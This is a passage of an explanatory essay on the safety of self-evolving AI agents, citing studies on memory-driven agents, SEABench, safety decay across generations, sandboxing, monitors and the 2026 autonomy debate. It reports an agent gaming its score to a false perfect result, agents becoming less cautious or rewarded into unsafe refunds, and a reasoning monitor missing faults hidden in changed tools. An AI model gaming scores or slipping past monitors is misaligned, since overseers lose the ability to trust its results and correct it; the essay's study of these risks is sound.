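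Longer inputs can make a model behave worse whatever they contain, which might explain the effect of memories. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this. Their agents stored memories of harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests. For comparison, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The percentages of harmful web requests that succeeded were:

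| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. The memories recorded how to complete tasks, but not when to stop. Part of the change was greater competence. In up to 17% of the web cases that became unsafe, and up to 39% of those in a simulated household, the memories mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. When agents could also remember refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but refused more harmless requests.

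*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as personal assistants and compared each self-changing agent with a copy that could not change. In 720 tests, the self-changing agents completed 47% of tasks, while the copies completed 36%. They also had 316 safety failures, and the copies had none. One agent, for example, built a tool that hid private details only on request instead of by default.

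The copies' zero failures are misleading because the researchers looked for tests that the copies would pass. Across all versions of the tests they tried, the self-changing agents failed in 32% of 3,435 attempts and the copies in 24%. Even this gap may be larger than in normal use, because the researchers kept rewriting tests to find ones that only the self-changing agents failed.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that small losses could accumulate unnoticed. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's safety, then after 50 generations the remaining share is

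$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

which is a loss of about 40%. This is a calculation, not a measurement, and the declines that researchers have measured are less regular. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, much of the damage came early. In one test by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating for it, and suddenly became much less safe. The paper's explanation of why safety tends to fall is more convincing than its arithmetic. Safety checks take effort and can lower performance, so selection tends to remove them unless the score counts safety too.

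None of these agents designed a new kind of learner, so they are only indirect evidence about a full AI-GA. But they show that harmless tasks and an accurate score are not enough to keep a changing system safe.

### How well the safeguards work

People still set the goals in nearly all these systems, including the hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues. This gives people some control, but it did not prevent the failures above. People wrote the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent gamed and chose the harmless tasks from which other agents learned to be less careful. If the third pillar succeeds, people will no longer choose most of the tasks.

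Isolation and good records have worked better. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs its agents in a sandbox, which limits what they can affect, and stops them after a set time. Its archive holds the code of every version, so the researchers could see which change had produced the false perfect score. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the main experiments. Ofria also used records to solve his problem. He tracked replication rates down each family line and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

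Reading the records is practical when a run produces a hundred or so short programs, but it wouldn't be for the trillions that AutoML-Zero tested. It also reveals much less about a learning rule like DiscoRL's, which is itself a neural network. Testing each change in isolation can miss problems that appear only later, in a different kind of task, as in SEABench. Das and colleagues tried a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% for agents that had changed their tools, because the reasoning could look normal while the fault was in the tool.

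Testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks or longer, so computation currently limits the speed of self-improvement and makes an overnight jump unlikely. This limit is less reassuring once a search has succeeded, because training a leading model already takes far more computation than Cotra estimates a human brain performs before adulthood. If a search found a learner as efficient as a brain, the computers used for the search could probably run many copies of it at once.

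The same kind of search can also find weaknesses, as Rainbow Teaming does with its archive of prompts that make language models misbehave. Samvelyan explains that variety helps because a prompt that works for one type of harm may need only small changes to work for another, and because safety training needs examples of many types. But the search is unlikely to reveal kinds of failure outside the categories people gave it, and it takes a lot of computation, according to *Rainbow Teaming* (2024).

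Finding a weakness is often easier than removing it. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as a reference raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A short round of safety training on an Absolute Zero model raised its safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Shao and colleagues describe these fixes as preliminary, and more thorough training might do better.

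### The 2026 dispute over full autonomy

Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads came out in September 2026, just after several AI company leaders joined a call to slow the technology down. The estimate added to a public dispute about whether AI should ever improve itself without people. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calling self-improvement without people probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that AI works much faster than people, so research will speed up as AI does more of it. He thinks the companies are getting close to full autonomy.

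John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a calmer view in the same article. For years, developers have used older models to help write the code for newer ones. He says attempts to have models improve AI systems by themselves have produced small gains but no big creative leaps.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent progress has come largely from tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as coding and mathematics, and that this does not make models good at deciding what to research. He also argues that a loop without new input would start repeating itself, like feedback between a microphone and a speaker. He cites a study in which agents tried to answer the research questions of unpublished papers. They handled the engineering well but persisted with approaches that were clearly failing.

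The two sides partly answer different questions, since Aguirre argues that full autonomy would be dangerous and the sceptics doubt that it is near. In Epoch AI's test, agents failed to match a recent human invention, which supports the sceptics about present models. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse without its archive of old versions, which supports Salvaggio's point about variety. But it also shows that a system can preserve variety by keeping old versions to build on.

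Salvaggio's main argument is also less comforting than it sounds, because if AI improves fastest at tasks a computer can mark, it may improve more slowly at honesty and caution, which are much harder to mark. An AI system could then become good enough at engineering to build its successor before anyone could reliably check what that successor would do.

### Whether simulated creatures could suffer

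Clune also worried that if an AI-GA copies evolution, its simulated creatures might suffer, as animals did on an enormous scale while evolution was producing human minds. He asked whether it would be right to run such a search even if it led to useful AI.

The argument depends first on whether a simulated creature can feel anything. Clune thinks a simulation of a whole person, down to each subatomic particle, would probably have feelings, and he sees no good reason to believe that complex artificial agents never will. Anyone who thinks feeling requires living tissue will disagree. Even if Clune is right, it is unclear how complex an agent has to be before it can feel. POET's simple walkers lose points when they fall, but that doesn't mean they feel pain.

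The argument also assumes that suffering would help the search or be hard to avoid. If other signals worked just as well, designers could leave suffering out. The question matters mainly because of the possible scale. By Cotra's figures, a search that needed only a billionth of evolution's computation would still use as much computation as a hundred million human lifetimes.
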